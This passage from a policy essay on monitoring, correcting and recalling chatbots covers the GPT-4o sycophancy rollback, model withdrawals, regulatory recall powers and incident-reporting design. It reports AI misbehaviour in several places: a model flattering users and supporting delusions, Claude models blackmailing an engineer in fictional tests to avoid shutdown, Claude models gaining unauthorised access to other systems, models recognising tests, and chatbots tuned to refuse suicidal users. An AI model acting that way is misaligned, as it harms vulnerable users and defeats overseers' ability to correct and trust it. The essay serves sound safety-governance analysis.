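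Combining the tasks makes an increase in errors easier to detect. Suppose the hospital expects four omissions a month in each of the three tasks and finds eight in each. If errors occur independently, a Poisson model gives about a 5% chance of seeing eight or more in a given task, but only about a 0.15% chance of seeing 24 or more across all three, where the hospital expected 12. A chatbot operator could similarly combine failures to recognise a suicidal user, whether the conversations began with homework or a breakup.

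Combining data can also hide a problem. Suppose a chatbot misses 1% of suicidal users who write in English and 10% of those who write in Welsh, and one conversation in 1,000 is in Welsh. The overall failure rate is 1.009%, so the Welsh problem is almost invisible. An operator would have to check smaller groups as well, so the method would save less work than intended.

Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that their list of capabilities is incomplete, that people cannot check every measure by hand, and that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring. They suggest using AI judges for the first round of screening but say these judges need validation too. The Parkinson's study supports that caution, since its screening model gave good ratings to conversations in which neurologists found critical errors. A hospital knows which task it has given a model, whereas a chatbot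 operator must infer the task from the conversation.

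## What would a correction or recall mean for a language model?

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can correct it without visiting customers. The maker of the infusion pump needed 11 weeks to update 11,940 machines, while OpenAI replaced a faulty model for hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users in about a day. Checking whether such a correction worked, or what else it changed, is much harder than making it.

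### Seven kinds of correction

After its chatbot told a woman with bipolar disorder that she no longer needed lithium, the telephone company could start by warning users. A warning takes hours to write, but it reaches only people who read it, and the chatbot can still give the same answer to the next person who asks.

The company could also change the *system instructions*, the hidden text that the model receives before each conversation, to forbid the model from endorsing stopping a prescribed drug. The change would affect every new conversation almost at once. But models do not always follow instructions, and the model might become useless to a patient whose psychiatrist has told her to taper off a drug.

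A *filter* is separate software that checks messages and blocks some of them. Filters often block too much. Anthropic concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that many users found the safeguards on its model Claude Fable 5 too broad. A filter for lithium advice might block a pharmacist's question about kidney damage.

Disabling the chatbot's memory would help if the chatbot had been storing the woman's wish to stop lithium from one day to the next, but other users would lose context they rely on, such as an allergy they mentioned in March. Liu and Liu propose that after a critical event, a health chatbot's operator should disable the feature involved within 24 hours, if technically feasible, and suspend the whole application only if the risk is systemic. They also want users to keep access to crisis resources, since a suicidal person may be mid-conversation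 when the operator suspends the application.

The telephone company can do all of this itself. Usually only the developer can retrain the model, and the operator can return to an earlier version only if the developer still offers one. The speeds below are rough estimates, except where OpenAI or Anthropic has shown how long the step takes.

| Correction | Speed | Reach | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
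| Warn users | Hours | People who see the warning and believe it | Confidence in the chatbot's good answers |
| Change system instructions | Hours | All new conversations with that operator's chatbot | Tone and helpfulness on other subjects |
| Add a filter | Days or weeks, with testing | Messages the filter recognises | Legitimate questions |
| Disable a feature | Hours to a day | Everyone who uses the feature | Saved context and habits built on it |
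| Retrain the model | Weeks or longer | Everyone who receives the new version | Unrelated behaviour |
| Return to an earlier version | About a day for GPT-4o | Everyone on the newer version | Recent improvements; old faults come back |
| Withdraw the model | Hours | All users and every business that built on it | Other companies' products, users' routines and attachments |

### The GPT-4o rollback

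OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it had supported delusions.

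OpenAI staff watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they knew the GPT-4o update had gone wrong. Late that night they changed the system instructions to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got it first, according to a post by Sam Altman in Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*.

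The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI also found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no test that could have stopped the launch measured it. OpenAI released the update because the small group of users who tried it liked it, and later called that the wrong decision. Asking users whether they like a chatbot is poorly suited to detecting sycophancy, because a sycophantic chatbot can please them.

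OpenAI promised to let problems of personality, reliability and deception block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment. It also promised tests for sycophancy, early trials with volunteers, and announcements of even subtle updates, with their known limitations. In its first notice about the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said users would be able to choose among several personalities. The company has kept at least part of its promise about announcements, since its *Model Release Notes* for February 2026 include a small change to GPT-5.2 Instant's response style.

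### The rollback as a device correction

No law required OpenAI to handle the update as a device maker would handle a faulty pump. The table compares the company's public account of the update with the steps of a device correction.

| Step | What OpenAI did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | Recognised it within three days of starting the release | Done |
| Report it to a regulator | Described no report | Missing |
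| Limit the danger | Changed the system instructions on Sunday night | Done |
| Correct every copy | Restored the previous version in about 24 hours | Done |
| Notify affected users | Published two explanations, but described no messages to people who had used the update | Missing |
| Find the root cause | Published an early assessment on 2 May | Partly done |
| Prevent recurrence | Announced sycophancy tests and stricter launch rules | Promised |
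| Check that the correction worked | Published no measurements from before and after | Missing |
| Submit to an outside check | Described none | Missing |

Notifying users mattered because the rollback changed only future answers. If ChatGPT had told a man on Saturday that he was right to stop his medication, he could still be following that advice on Wednesday. Six months later, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If that rate already applied, about 350,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users showed such signs that week. OpenAI could have placed a warning in each conversation that included answers from the faulty version.

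The missing effectiveness check is just as serious, because a rollback fixes the problem only if the earlier version was safe. Adam Raine died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, so whatever ChatGPT told him came from earlier versions. Most of Morrin and colleagues' dated cases began within a six-month period, and the faulty update was in use for only a few days of it. A device maker would have had to investigate those cases before closing its file.

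Outside checks have since become more common. After Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the company's changes and its plan for an independent review by METR.

### Harm from withdrawing a model

Removing a model that people like can also provoke a backlash, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. It dropped the model from ChatGPT for most users on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it for paying users within days after an outcry. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said this was because newer models had improved and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That share was small partly because free users could not choose the model, and 0.1% of 800 million people would still be 800,000.

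The retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT was a product decision rather than a safety recall, and it was incomplete. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that old conversations continued with newer models, some business customers kept GPT-4o until 3 April, and other companies could still build on it through the programming interface. If GPT-4o had been dangerous, people could still have encountered it in those companies' products.

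Many users grieved. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts with the hashtag #keep4o from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person wished for "a chance to say goodbye". *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had cried all morning.

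In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and found that posting peaked around GPT-4o's retirement in February. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 36.7% cited trust or an ongoing relationship and 28.2% cited the lack of an equivalent replacement.

Researchers disagree about what these reactions mean. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) suggests reading them as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgment that the new models were less capable. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional warmth may lead users to oppose its removal, which makes the attachment a safety concern. Wu argues that users objected to how OpenAI made the decision, as well as to losing a model they preferred.

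Both readings could be right about different people, but the posts cannot show how common either reaction was. Lai's sample came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who accepted the change had no reason to post. Nobody followed up with the users to see whether any became ill.

A regulator would still face a dilemma, because the people most attached to a model may be both those it endangers most and those its sudden removal hurts most. Lai recommends planned endings, with measures such as archives, temporary optional access to the old model, or ways to carry parts of the relationship over to a new one. These suit an ordinary retirement, but if a model were encouraging suicide, continued access would prolong the danger to users, so it would be safer to withdraw the model at once and offer human support.

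### Why a fix is hard to prove

The pump's engineers knew exactly when it failed, so they could press the key at that moment 200 times. Nobody can list every way a chatbot user might reveal that she wants to stop her medicine. Even if testers could draw typical conversations at random, they would need about 30,000 without a dangerous answer to be 95% confident that a rate of one in 10,000 had fallen (0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05).

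Training can also teach a model to pass a test without changing how it behaves elsewhere. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied older Claude models that sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on cases like those in the test improved the models' scores on it, but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people about their own ethical dilemmas worked better and cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though the training cases looked quite different from the test.

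A developer that corrects flattery by training a model on examples of flattery might fix little else. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads research at Anthropic into how models work internally, so this is a developer's assessment of its own methods.

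The same correction may also affect two models differently. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic trained models on different written specifications and then gave them identical examples of preferences about cheese. The models learned different values from those examples, which showed in their preferences about art and transport and in their political opinions. Anthropic calls this a toy demonstration, but it suggests that a developer should repeat its checks when it applies an old fix to a new model.

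In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained models to reduce ten kinds of failure, one at a time, and for all ten it found fixes that improved scores on the target benchmarks without making the models less capable. Developers may therefore be able to find candidate corrections quickly. But this kind of evidence was misleading in the blackmail experiments, and a model's manner with distressed users can get worse even if the model remains just as capable.

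A stronger check would test the model in situations the fix's designers had never seen, then sample real conversations after release. Testers would also have to consider whether the model recognised the test, as newer Claude models may have done in AISI's investigation. Reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable check because, as Lindsey notes, Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing its reasoning down.

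### Who could order a recall?

The European Commission has the clearest power. Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, it may request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model "where necessary and appropriate", and it can fine a developer that refuses.

The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue. If the developer of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the matter. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces a recital confirming that developers also have procedural rights. These procedures protect companies from a hasty order, but a dangerous model could stay in use during negotiations.

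On 11 September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had caused several incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

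That doubt would not protect a chatbot already on sale from a recall, but the threshold for ordering one is unclear. Article 93 requires serious concern about a systemic risk before the Commission can request measures to reduce it, but does not state that condition for recalls. The Commission could try to order a recall over a small number of deaths, though it would have to show that no milder measure was enough.

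In the US, no agency has clear authority to recall a general-purpose chatbot because it harms users. The FDA could act only if the chatbot were a medical device. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, has made companies delete models in settlements, including one in 2021 with the photo app Everalbum, but that case concerned misuse of people's photos. A court might order changes to a chatbot at the end of a lawsuit, which could take years.

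The federal government has nevertheless used export controls to force two models off the market. On 12 June 2026 it issued a directive barring foreign nationals, even those inside the US, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, because it feared that hostile actors could get around the models' safeguards. Anthropic announced the same day that it was disabling both models for all customers.

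The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm warned businesses that the models might be embedded in their sales platforms and programming tools, and that a substitute might need new checks. For example, a hospital that had tested one model's discharge summaries could not assume that another model's would be as accurate.

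Anthropic objected to "recalling a commercial model" over what it considered a narrow weakness that other companies' models shared. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. The company had an interest in keeping its product on sale, but it had received no written details of the government's concern. A device maker facing a mandatory recall gets a hearing and a stated legal test.

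The government relaxed the controls about two and a half weeks later. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to give federal authorities its frontier models for testing before release. The company also said it would work with other companies on a common scale for rating the severity of safeguard failures. The episode shows that a government can have a model switched off within hours, but export controls exist to protect national security and are poorly suited to dealing with a chatbot that encourages delusions.

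### Models that people have downloaded

None of these powers can bring back an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. A recall order could make the developer stop offering the file, but existing copies would keep working, even without an internet connection. Some owners will have modified their copies and shared them under new names. After the GPT-4o episode, a commentator named Roetzer told the Marketing AI Institute that nobody can roll back such a model.

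The pump's maker could trace its machines because it knew which hospitals had bought them. A developer of open weights often doesn't know who has copies. It could still publish a warning and a corrected version, and ask websites that host the faulty file to remove or label it. A regulator could concentrate on operators, since a company that offers the model as a public chatbot is easy to find and can replace it. These steps would protect most people who use open models through a commercial service, but not someone who runs a copy at home.

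Developers could also ask people to register for safety notices when they download a model. Some would refuse or give a false address, so testing before release matters more for open weights than for a model the developer can change later. One advantage of open weights is that a person who depends on a model can keep it, and a business can finish testing a replacement before it switches.

### Approving updates in advance

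Developers change chatbots so often that a regulator could not review every update from scratch. Since December 2022, US device law has offered a partial solution by letting FDA approve a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they carry. It can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

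Suppose a company sells a program that finds collapsed lungs on X-rays. Its plan might allow it to retrain the program every year on new images, as long as each version still finds at least 95% of the cases in a fixed test set. If a version finds only 93%, the company cannot release it under the plan.

A similar change control plan for ChatGPT might have let OpenAI retrain GPT-4o on users' ratings if the new version passed a list of tests. It would probably not have stopped the April 2025 update, because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy to include. A plan written a month later could have included one, and a regulator could then have enforced the test, which OpenAI had only promised to run. Change control plans are therefore better at preventing known faults from returning than at catching new ones.

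A chatbot also has no single intended use to set the limits of a plan. Liu and Liu instead suggest sorting updates to health chatbots by type of change. The company would validate minor releases itself and document the results. A new model, a revised prompt template or a new link to users' data might need independent reassessment. Each release would have a change log and a chosen set of warning signs to monitor, so that the company could reverse it quickly.

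This scheme could delay urgent corrections if applied strictly. OpenAI's edit to its system instructions that Sunday night might have counted as a major change, and the flattering version would have kept running during an independent review. A plan for chatbots would need an exception that lets the company make an emergency correction first and submit it for review within a few days.

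## How could a chatbot scheme avoid the failures of device vigilance?

Most weaknesses of device vigilance have a plausible remedy, but some remedies conflict. For example, companies may report more incidents if they have legal protection, but that protection can also make it harder for a family to hold a company responsible.

The fullest published design comes from four researchers at Stanford University. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025), in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, reviewed 21 studies of US reporting systems in public health, transport and digital safety, and drew five design features from them. They then looked for those features in 11 existing systems, from FDA's database of drug reactions to California's register of data breaches. These are the five features, with what the researchers recommend for AI:

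- *Reportable events:* start with a short, clear list of severe events.
- *Continuous evaluation:* revise the list as the risks change. California has amended its data breach law several times, for instance to cover biometric identifiers.
- *Penalties and liability protections:* make sure that an honest report does not leave a company worse off than silence.
- *Mandatory and voluntary reporting:* require reports of severe events from the main developers, and let anyone else report anything.
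- *Data access:* share the reports with other agencies, researchers and the public, without identifying details where necessary.

Gailmard and colleagues want compulsory reporting to be narrow because a vague or broad duty leaves an agency with many reports it cannot use. FDA's Sentinel programme, which monitors medical products, began with a few narrowly defined events and expanded as its systems matured. Gailmard and colleagues concede that a narrow list could steer scarce resources towards speculative harms. This is a real risk for chatbots, because the severe events they give as examples are safety-critical failures, malicious behaviour by a model and security breaches. A single user's suicide would be covered only if lawmakers added it to the list.

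### Learning from what works

Price (2026), a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* that reports of failures are not enough. He points out that even a perfect version of MAUDE would hold only a fraction of what regulators need to know about medical AI, because it collects individual failures and not overall performance. Botching fewer operations, as he puts it, is different from improving surgery, so he wants hospitals and developers to share successes too, such as a program that works unusually well for one group of patients.

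Under such a scheme, a chatbot operator that found a better way to persuade suicidal users to call a friend would have to tell its competitors. Companies might then invest less in finding such methods, since others could copy them for free. Price thinks this risk is small in medicine because hospitals mostly want better care and can adjust their routines cheaply. His argument is weaker for chatbots, whose developers compete for the same users and may spend a lot on safety research. Lawmakers could limit the duty to share to methods that prevent serious harm, which are probably not the main reason people choose one chatbot over another.

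### Who must report?

Gailmard and colleagues would place the duty on the main developers, who understand the models best. But a developer may not know that a particular user exists. When the woman with bipolar disorder stopped taking lithium, her brother wrote to the telephone company, which had her conversations but could not inspect the model. A chatbot scheme could require the operator to report the incident and notify the developer, who would then have to check other companies' products for the same fault.

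People other than the operator also have useful information. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, compares nine industries and describes how US pesticide monitoring draws on farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and several government agencies. No single group sees most of the harm, and the same may be true of AI. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, by Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Users, relatives and clinicians therefore need a way to report directly to the regulator, because an operator could ignore their reports.

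Small companies will object to the cost. *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), written for the think tank Paragon Health Institute, warns that expensive monitoring of medical AI would widen the gap between rich and poor health systems. It recommends voluntary monitoring, limited to devices that are both unpredictable and capable of meaningful harm.

Their concern applies much more to audits than to incident reports. At the rate in the invented figures used earlier, 450 reportable deaths a year among a billion users, an operator with 100,000 users would expect to report one death every 22 years. An audit costs money even if nothing has gone wrong, so it makes sense to exempt small operators from audits but not from reporting deaths. A companion app with 20,000 users may attract unusually lonely people, and a reporting exemption based on size would leave them out of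 the scheme.

### Narrow or broad triggers?

A short list of severe events makes fast reporting possible. Gailmard and colleagues describe a US rule that gave developers of automated driving systems one day to submit data about an accident. The rule helped reveal weaknesses in the vehicles' software quickly and allowed timely recall notices. A crash is easier to recognise than harm from a conversation, but a chatbot operator could still send a short notice within days of learning about a death and report its findings later. The deadline would not shorten the time it takes the operator to learn of the death, which could be months.

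The case for a broad duty to report is that near misses are far more common than injuries. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and less than 1% caused major harm, and another estimate that near misses can be 300 times as common as harm. Sidhu and colleagues add that some harms look insignificant one at a time but are severe in total. For example, if a chatbot slightly encourages thousands of people to distrust their families, no single conversation may seem worth reporting.

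A duty to report every near miss could easily overwhelm a regulator. If each of the 450 deaths corresponded to 300 near misses, there would be 135,000 near misses a year. Reading the reports at 15 minutes each would occupy about 20 people full time, not counting any investigation.

Narrow rules have a different problem, because companies look for ways around them. Some US states did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data. According to Wei and Heim, companies stayed silent even when the thieves had also taken the decryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Carmakers that had a vague duty instead denied that faults affected safety, and one later recalled cars for those same faults. A chatbot operator could similarly insist that a dangerous reply followed its guidelines.

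A reasonable compromise would require the operator to report individually each death, suicide attempt, psychiatric emergency or serious injury to which a conversation could plausibly have contributed. The operator would list dangerous replies that hurt nobody in a quarterly summary, and anyone could report a near miss voluntarily. To write the summary, the operator would have to group and count similar complaints, which Philips never had to do with its complaints about black dust. If complaints of one kind rose by a set amount, the operator would have to investigate, even if no single complaint justified it.

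Sidhu and colleagues point out that nobody has settled whether a fault that affects many people counts as one incident or many. The summary could therefore give both figures, such as one fault in the memory feature and 800 affected conversations.

### Could reporting make chatbots less helpful?

An operator that wants fewer reportable conversations could have its chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all. A user who has told nobody else that she feels suicidal would then receive only a helpline number, which she might not call. The operator's record would look excellent even if she got no help.

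Price has long worried that excessive caution will keep useful AI out of medicine, but he thinks a duty to disclose is unlikely to do this. He says so only briefly and mainly has hospitals in mind. A hospital that stops using a helpful program loses something it values, whereas a chatbot operator loses very little when it turns away a suicidal user.

Regulators would therefore have to measure refusals as well as dangerous replies. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a paper on chatbots as a source of mental health support, recommends that companies' reports to state attorneys general include false alarms, missed cases and the time it takes to hand a user over. Suppose 1,500 of an operator's million conversations involve suicidal users. A filter that replaces the chatbot's answer with a crisis number catches 1,425 of them, or 95%. It also interrupts 2% of the other conversations, about 20,000,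 which may include those of novelists and nursing students. A report that gave only the 95% figure would omit these false alarms, about 14 for each conversation correctly caught.

Even the full figures would not show whether the crisis number helped. A regulator could also ask clinicians to judge a sample of the chatbot's replies to suicidal users, and count a cold refusal as a failure.

### Public or confidential reports?

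Public reports let outsiders look for patterns that a regulator has missed. Surgeons could not do this for staplers while FDA withheld most of the reports from the public. All 11 systems that Gailmard and colleagues compared offer the public at least some data, although several provide only summaries or anonymised reports.

Chatbot reports are harder to publish because the best evidence is a private conversation. Removing a user's name may not conceal her identity if she described her divorce, village and job. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had pseudonymised or combined. Developers may also have good reason to withhold details that would help someone defeat a safeguard.

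A scheme could publish a short entry for each incident, with the month, the chatbot version, the kind of failure and the outcome, and let only approved researchers read the conversation. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) recommends secure collections of anonymised cases for independent researchers and public health authorities. It also recommends that companies include borderline cases in which nobody reported harm, since these may reveal early warning signs. Its researchers had to find their own cases through channels that reached few people.

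In the US, a company might also argue that a duty to report violates its freedom of speech, which includes a right not to speak. Courts more readily uphold requirements to disclose plain commercial facts than requirements to express a view. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a California rule requiring online businesses to assess how their products might expose children to harmful material. The court objected that the rule forced businesses to give opinions, even though the state would have kept the assessments confidential.

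It is safer to require facts in an incident report, such as the date, the model version, the replies and the injury. Virginia's shelved bill would have required operators to explain why they connected an injury to the chatbot, which is closer to an opinion. Lawmakers could leave that judgment to the regulator, which would also make it harder for an operator to avoid reporting by deciding there was no connection.

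### Should reporters have legal protection?

Fear of legal consequences is one of the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if lawyers could not obtain the report.

The best-known example of effective protection for people who report is in aviation. Pilots and other aviation workers can report their own mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the FAA cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, and its reports have revealed hazards that no other source had shown.

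NASA also runs a similar system for US railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. AI developers may respond more like railways than airlines, because they compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. A company that reports a death also has more to lose than a pilot who admits to misreading an instrument.

Protecting reports from use in court can make it harder for people who have been harmed to hold companies accountable. If a company could keep a conversation out of court by attaching it to a report, Adam Raine's parents might have lost their main evidence. Accountability can also prevent harm. When US states made companies report data breaches to the state attorney general, consumer complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1%, possibly because companies became more careful. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning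 and accountability well, and they suggest that governments may need a separate system for each.

One system could let engineers and safety staff at chatbot companies report problems confidentially to a body that cannot punish anyone. An engineer who noticed that a crisis filter had been off all weekend could report it without giving her name. A separate, compulsory system would still require her employer to report serious incidents to a regulator.

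Gailmard and colleagues would also protect a company from punitive enforcement if it reports promptly and openly and has not been wilfully negligent. This protection should probably cover fines but not lawsuits by victims. A court could exclude the report from evidence but admit the conversation and the company's ordinary records. The law would have to specify which records companies must keep, because they sometimes write less down when they expect a lawsuit.

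### One central body or existing agencies?

Gailmard and colleagues prefer to extend existing reporting systems where possible. Reports of faults in AI medical devices would go to the FDA, and reports of faults in aircraft would go to the aviation system. This saves money and uses the agencies' expertise, but no agency is the obvious one to receive reports about general-purpose chatbots, because their harms fall under so many.

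Reporting requirements can overlap when agencies do not coordinate. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of which duplicate one another. A chatbot operator that had to decide which of several agencies to notify of a user's death might file the same report repeatedly or choose the wrong agency.

Several groups have proposed a more centralised system. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, suggests a national hub for voluntary reports, probably run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Congress could create this more easily than a compulsory scheme, but a company could still keep quiet, as OpenAI did about the German wiki. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on security and technology, recommends a common framework for agencies and suggests that a safety board could find the root causes of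 significant incidents.

A separate investigation board matters because a regulator may have reasons to avoid finding a problem. For example, a thorough investigation could embarrass a regulator that had approved a failed correction. In aviation, airlines operate the aircraft, the FAA regulates them, and the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot issue rules. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, argues that without this separation, operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

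A single office could receive every chatbot report and forward each one to the right agency, while a separate board investigated the worst cases. If each of the 450 deaths took 40 hours to investigate, the work would occupy about 11 people full time. If the office also accepted 135,000 near-miss reports, reading them would occupy another 20. The total of about 30 people is slightly fewer than the 36 in the EU unit that evaluates AI models, but it leaves out injuries, managers and court cases, so the true number would be considerably higher.

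Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), a brief by three of the researchers behind the Stanford design, argues that governments can build such a system in steps, without massive spending or a new agency. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise presents reporting as a starting point that need not bring other requirements. Both may be right about collecting reports, but investigation costs more, and FDA's unfilled recall posts show the risk of designs that depend on future hiring.

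Universities could do some of the work. In a project called RADAR, academic researchers investigated suspected drug reactions and identified some of them sooner than the FDA did alone. Chatbot researchers could do the same only if the law gave them access to the conversations.

### Waiting for reports or looking for harm

Compulsory reports still depend on someone noticing the harm. A regulator can also look for harm directly, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and health care organisations do through the Vaccine Safety Datalink. Analysts check medical records for illnesses that are more common than expected after a vaccination, and repeat the check as new records arrive. Gailmard and colleagues cite evidence that this *sequential monitoring* finds signals faster and with greater statistical power.

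The method has to account for repeated testing. If analysts test a harmless vaccine after each of ten equal batches of data, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, they have about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. They can bring the total back to 5% by lowering the limit for each test to about 1%.

An operator could monitor a new chatbot version in the same way. Suppose clinicians read 500 random conversations a day, expect five to contain a dangerous reply, and will raise an alarm if they find 12 or more on the first day. With a safe version, a Poisson model gives about a 0.5% chance of a false alarm that day. If the new version has tripled the rate of dangerous replies, they have about an 80% chance of catching it that day, whereas an FDA-ordered study of a device can take years.

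At ten minutes per conversation, this would take ten clinicians working full days, every day. OpenAI could afford that, but a small operator could not. Coleman and Pencina suggest a cheaper approach for some medical AI, in which the maker repeats its original tests at longer and longer intervals as long as the results stay stable. A chatbot operator would have to return to the shortest interval with every new version.

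Active monitoring raises the strongest privacy objection, because it means reading the conversations of people who have not complained. Reading a random sample is much less intrusive than using software to scan everyone for signs of illness, but reviewers would still read private disclosures. Operators could remove names, forbid reviewers from tracing users, and let users opt out. But if people in distress opted out more often than others, the sample would make the chatbot look safer than it is.

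This kind of monitoring also measures replies rather than injuries. The CDC can see whether a vaccinated child went to hospital, but few people would want their chatbot company to have their medical records.

### Periodic reports with usage figures

Operators could also publish safety reports on fixed dates. Gorijavolu and colleagues want periodic safety reports for language models that give guidance to patients, similar to those that device makers write in the EU. The reports should include how much people use the product, because the number of incident reports alone cannot give a rate. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) recommends estimating exposure and harm separately.

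For a chatbot, the report could give the number of users and conversations, the share of sampled replies that clinicians judged dangerous, and the share of refusals they judged unnecessary. It could also describe each correction and whether it worked, which would supply some of the positive evidence that Price wants. Companies may call usage figures a trade secret, but OpenAI already announces its weekly user numbers when they are favorable.

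The definitions have to stay the same from one report to the next, or the reports will not show a trend, as with OpenAI's estimates of users in distress. But Gailmard and colleagues are right that definitions must change as new harms appear. An operator could report figures under both the old and new definitions for a year, so readers could see how much of any increase came from the change in definitions.

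### Remedies for the ten weaknesses

| Device weakness | Design remedy | Evidence for the remedy | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late reports | A short notice within days of a named event, with findings later | Gailmard and colleagues link one-day reports about automated vehicles to timely recalls | Operators may learn of harm months afterwards |
| Misclassified events | Companies report facts, and the regulator chooses the category | Indirect: complaints fell by 13.1% where states closed a reporting loophole | Clinicians often disagree about whether a reply was harmful |
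| Under-reporting | Direct channels for users, relatives and clinicians, and confidential ones for employees | Aviation's system has more than two million reports, but its railway copy attracted few companies | Nobody would know what share of cases was still missing |
| Hidden reports | Public entries without identifying details, and conversations for approved researchers | All 11 systems that Gailmard and colleagues compared give the public some data | A conversation can identify its user even without a name |
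| Withheld complaints | Quarterly summaries of similar complaints, with a set increase that triggers an investigation | Philips shows the need, but no direct test of the remedy | The operator decides which complaints are similar |
| Missing denominators | Periodic reports of users, conversations and sampled failure rates | Sound in principle, but untested for chatbots | Operators can count dangerous replies but not injuries |
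| Incomplete reports | Required details, including the model version and the preserved conversation | Ezell and colleagues specify such records for AI agents, but have not shown that they reduce harm | Longer storage threatens users' privacy |
| Slow studies | Sequential monitoring of every new version | Faster detection of signals in vaccine records | Delusions that develop over months |
| Faults visible only in aggregate | Random samples, with results for different groups of users | Random sampling of a Parkinson's chatbot found errors that screening had missed | Small groups and very rare failures |
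| Thin oversight | A short compulsory list, a separate investigation board and university partners | The RADAR project found some drug reactions sooner than FDA did alone | Stable funding, and access to developers' evidence |
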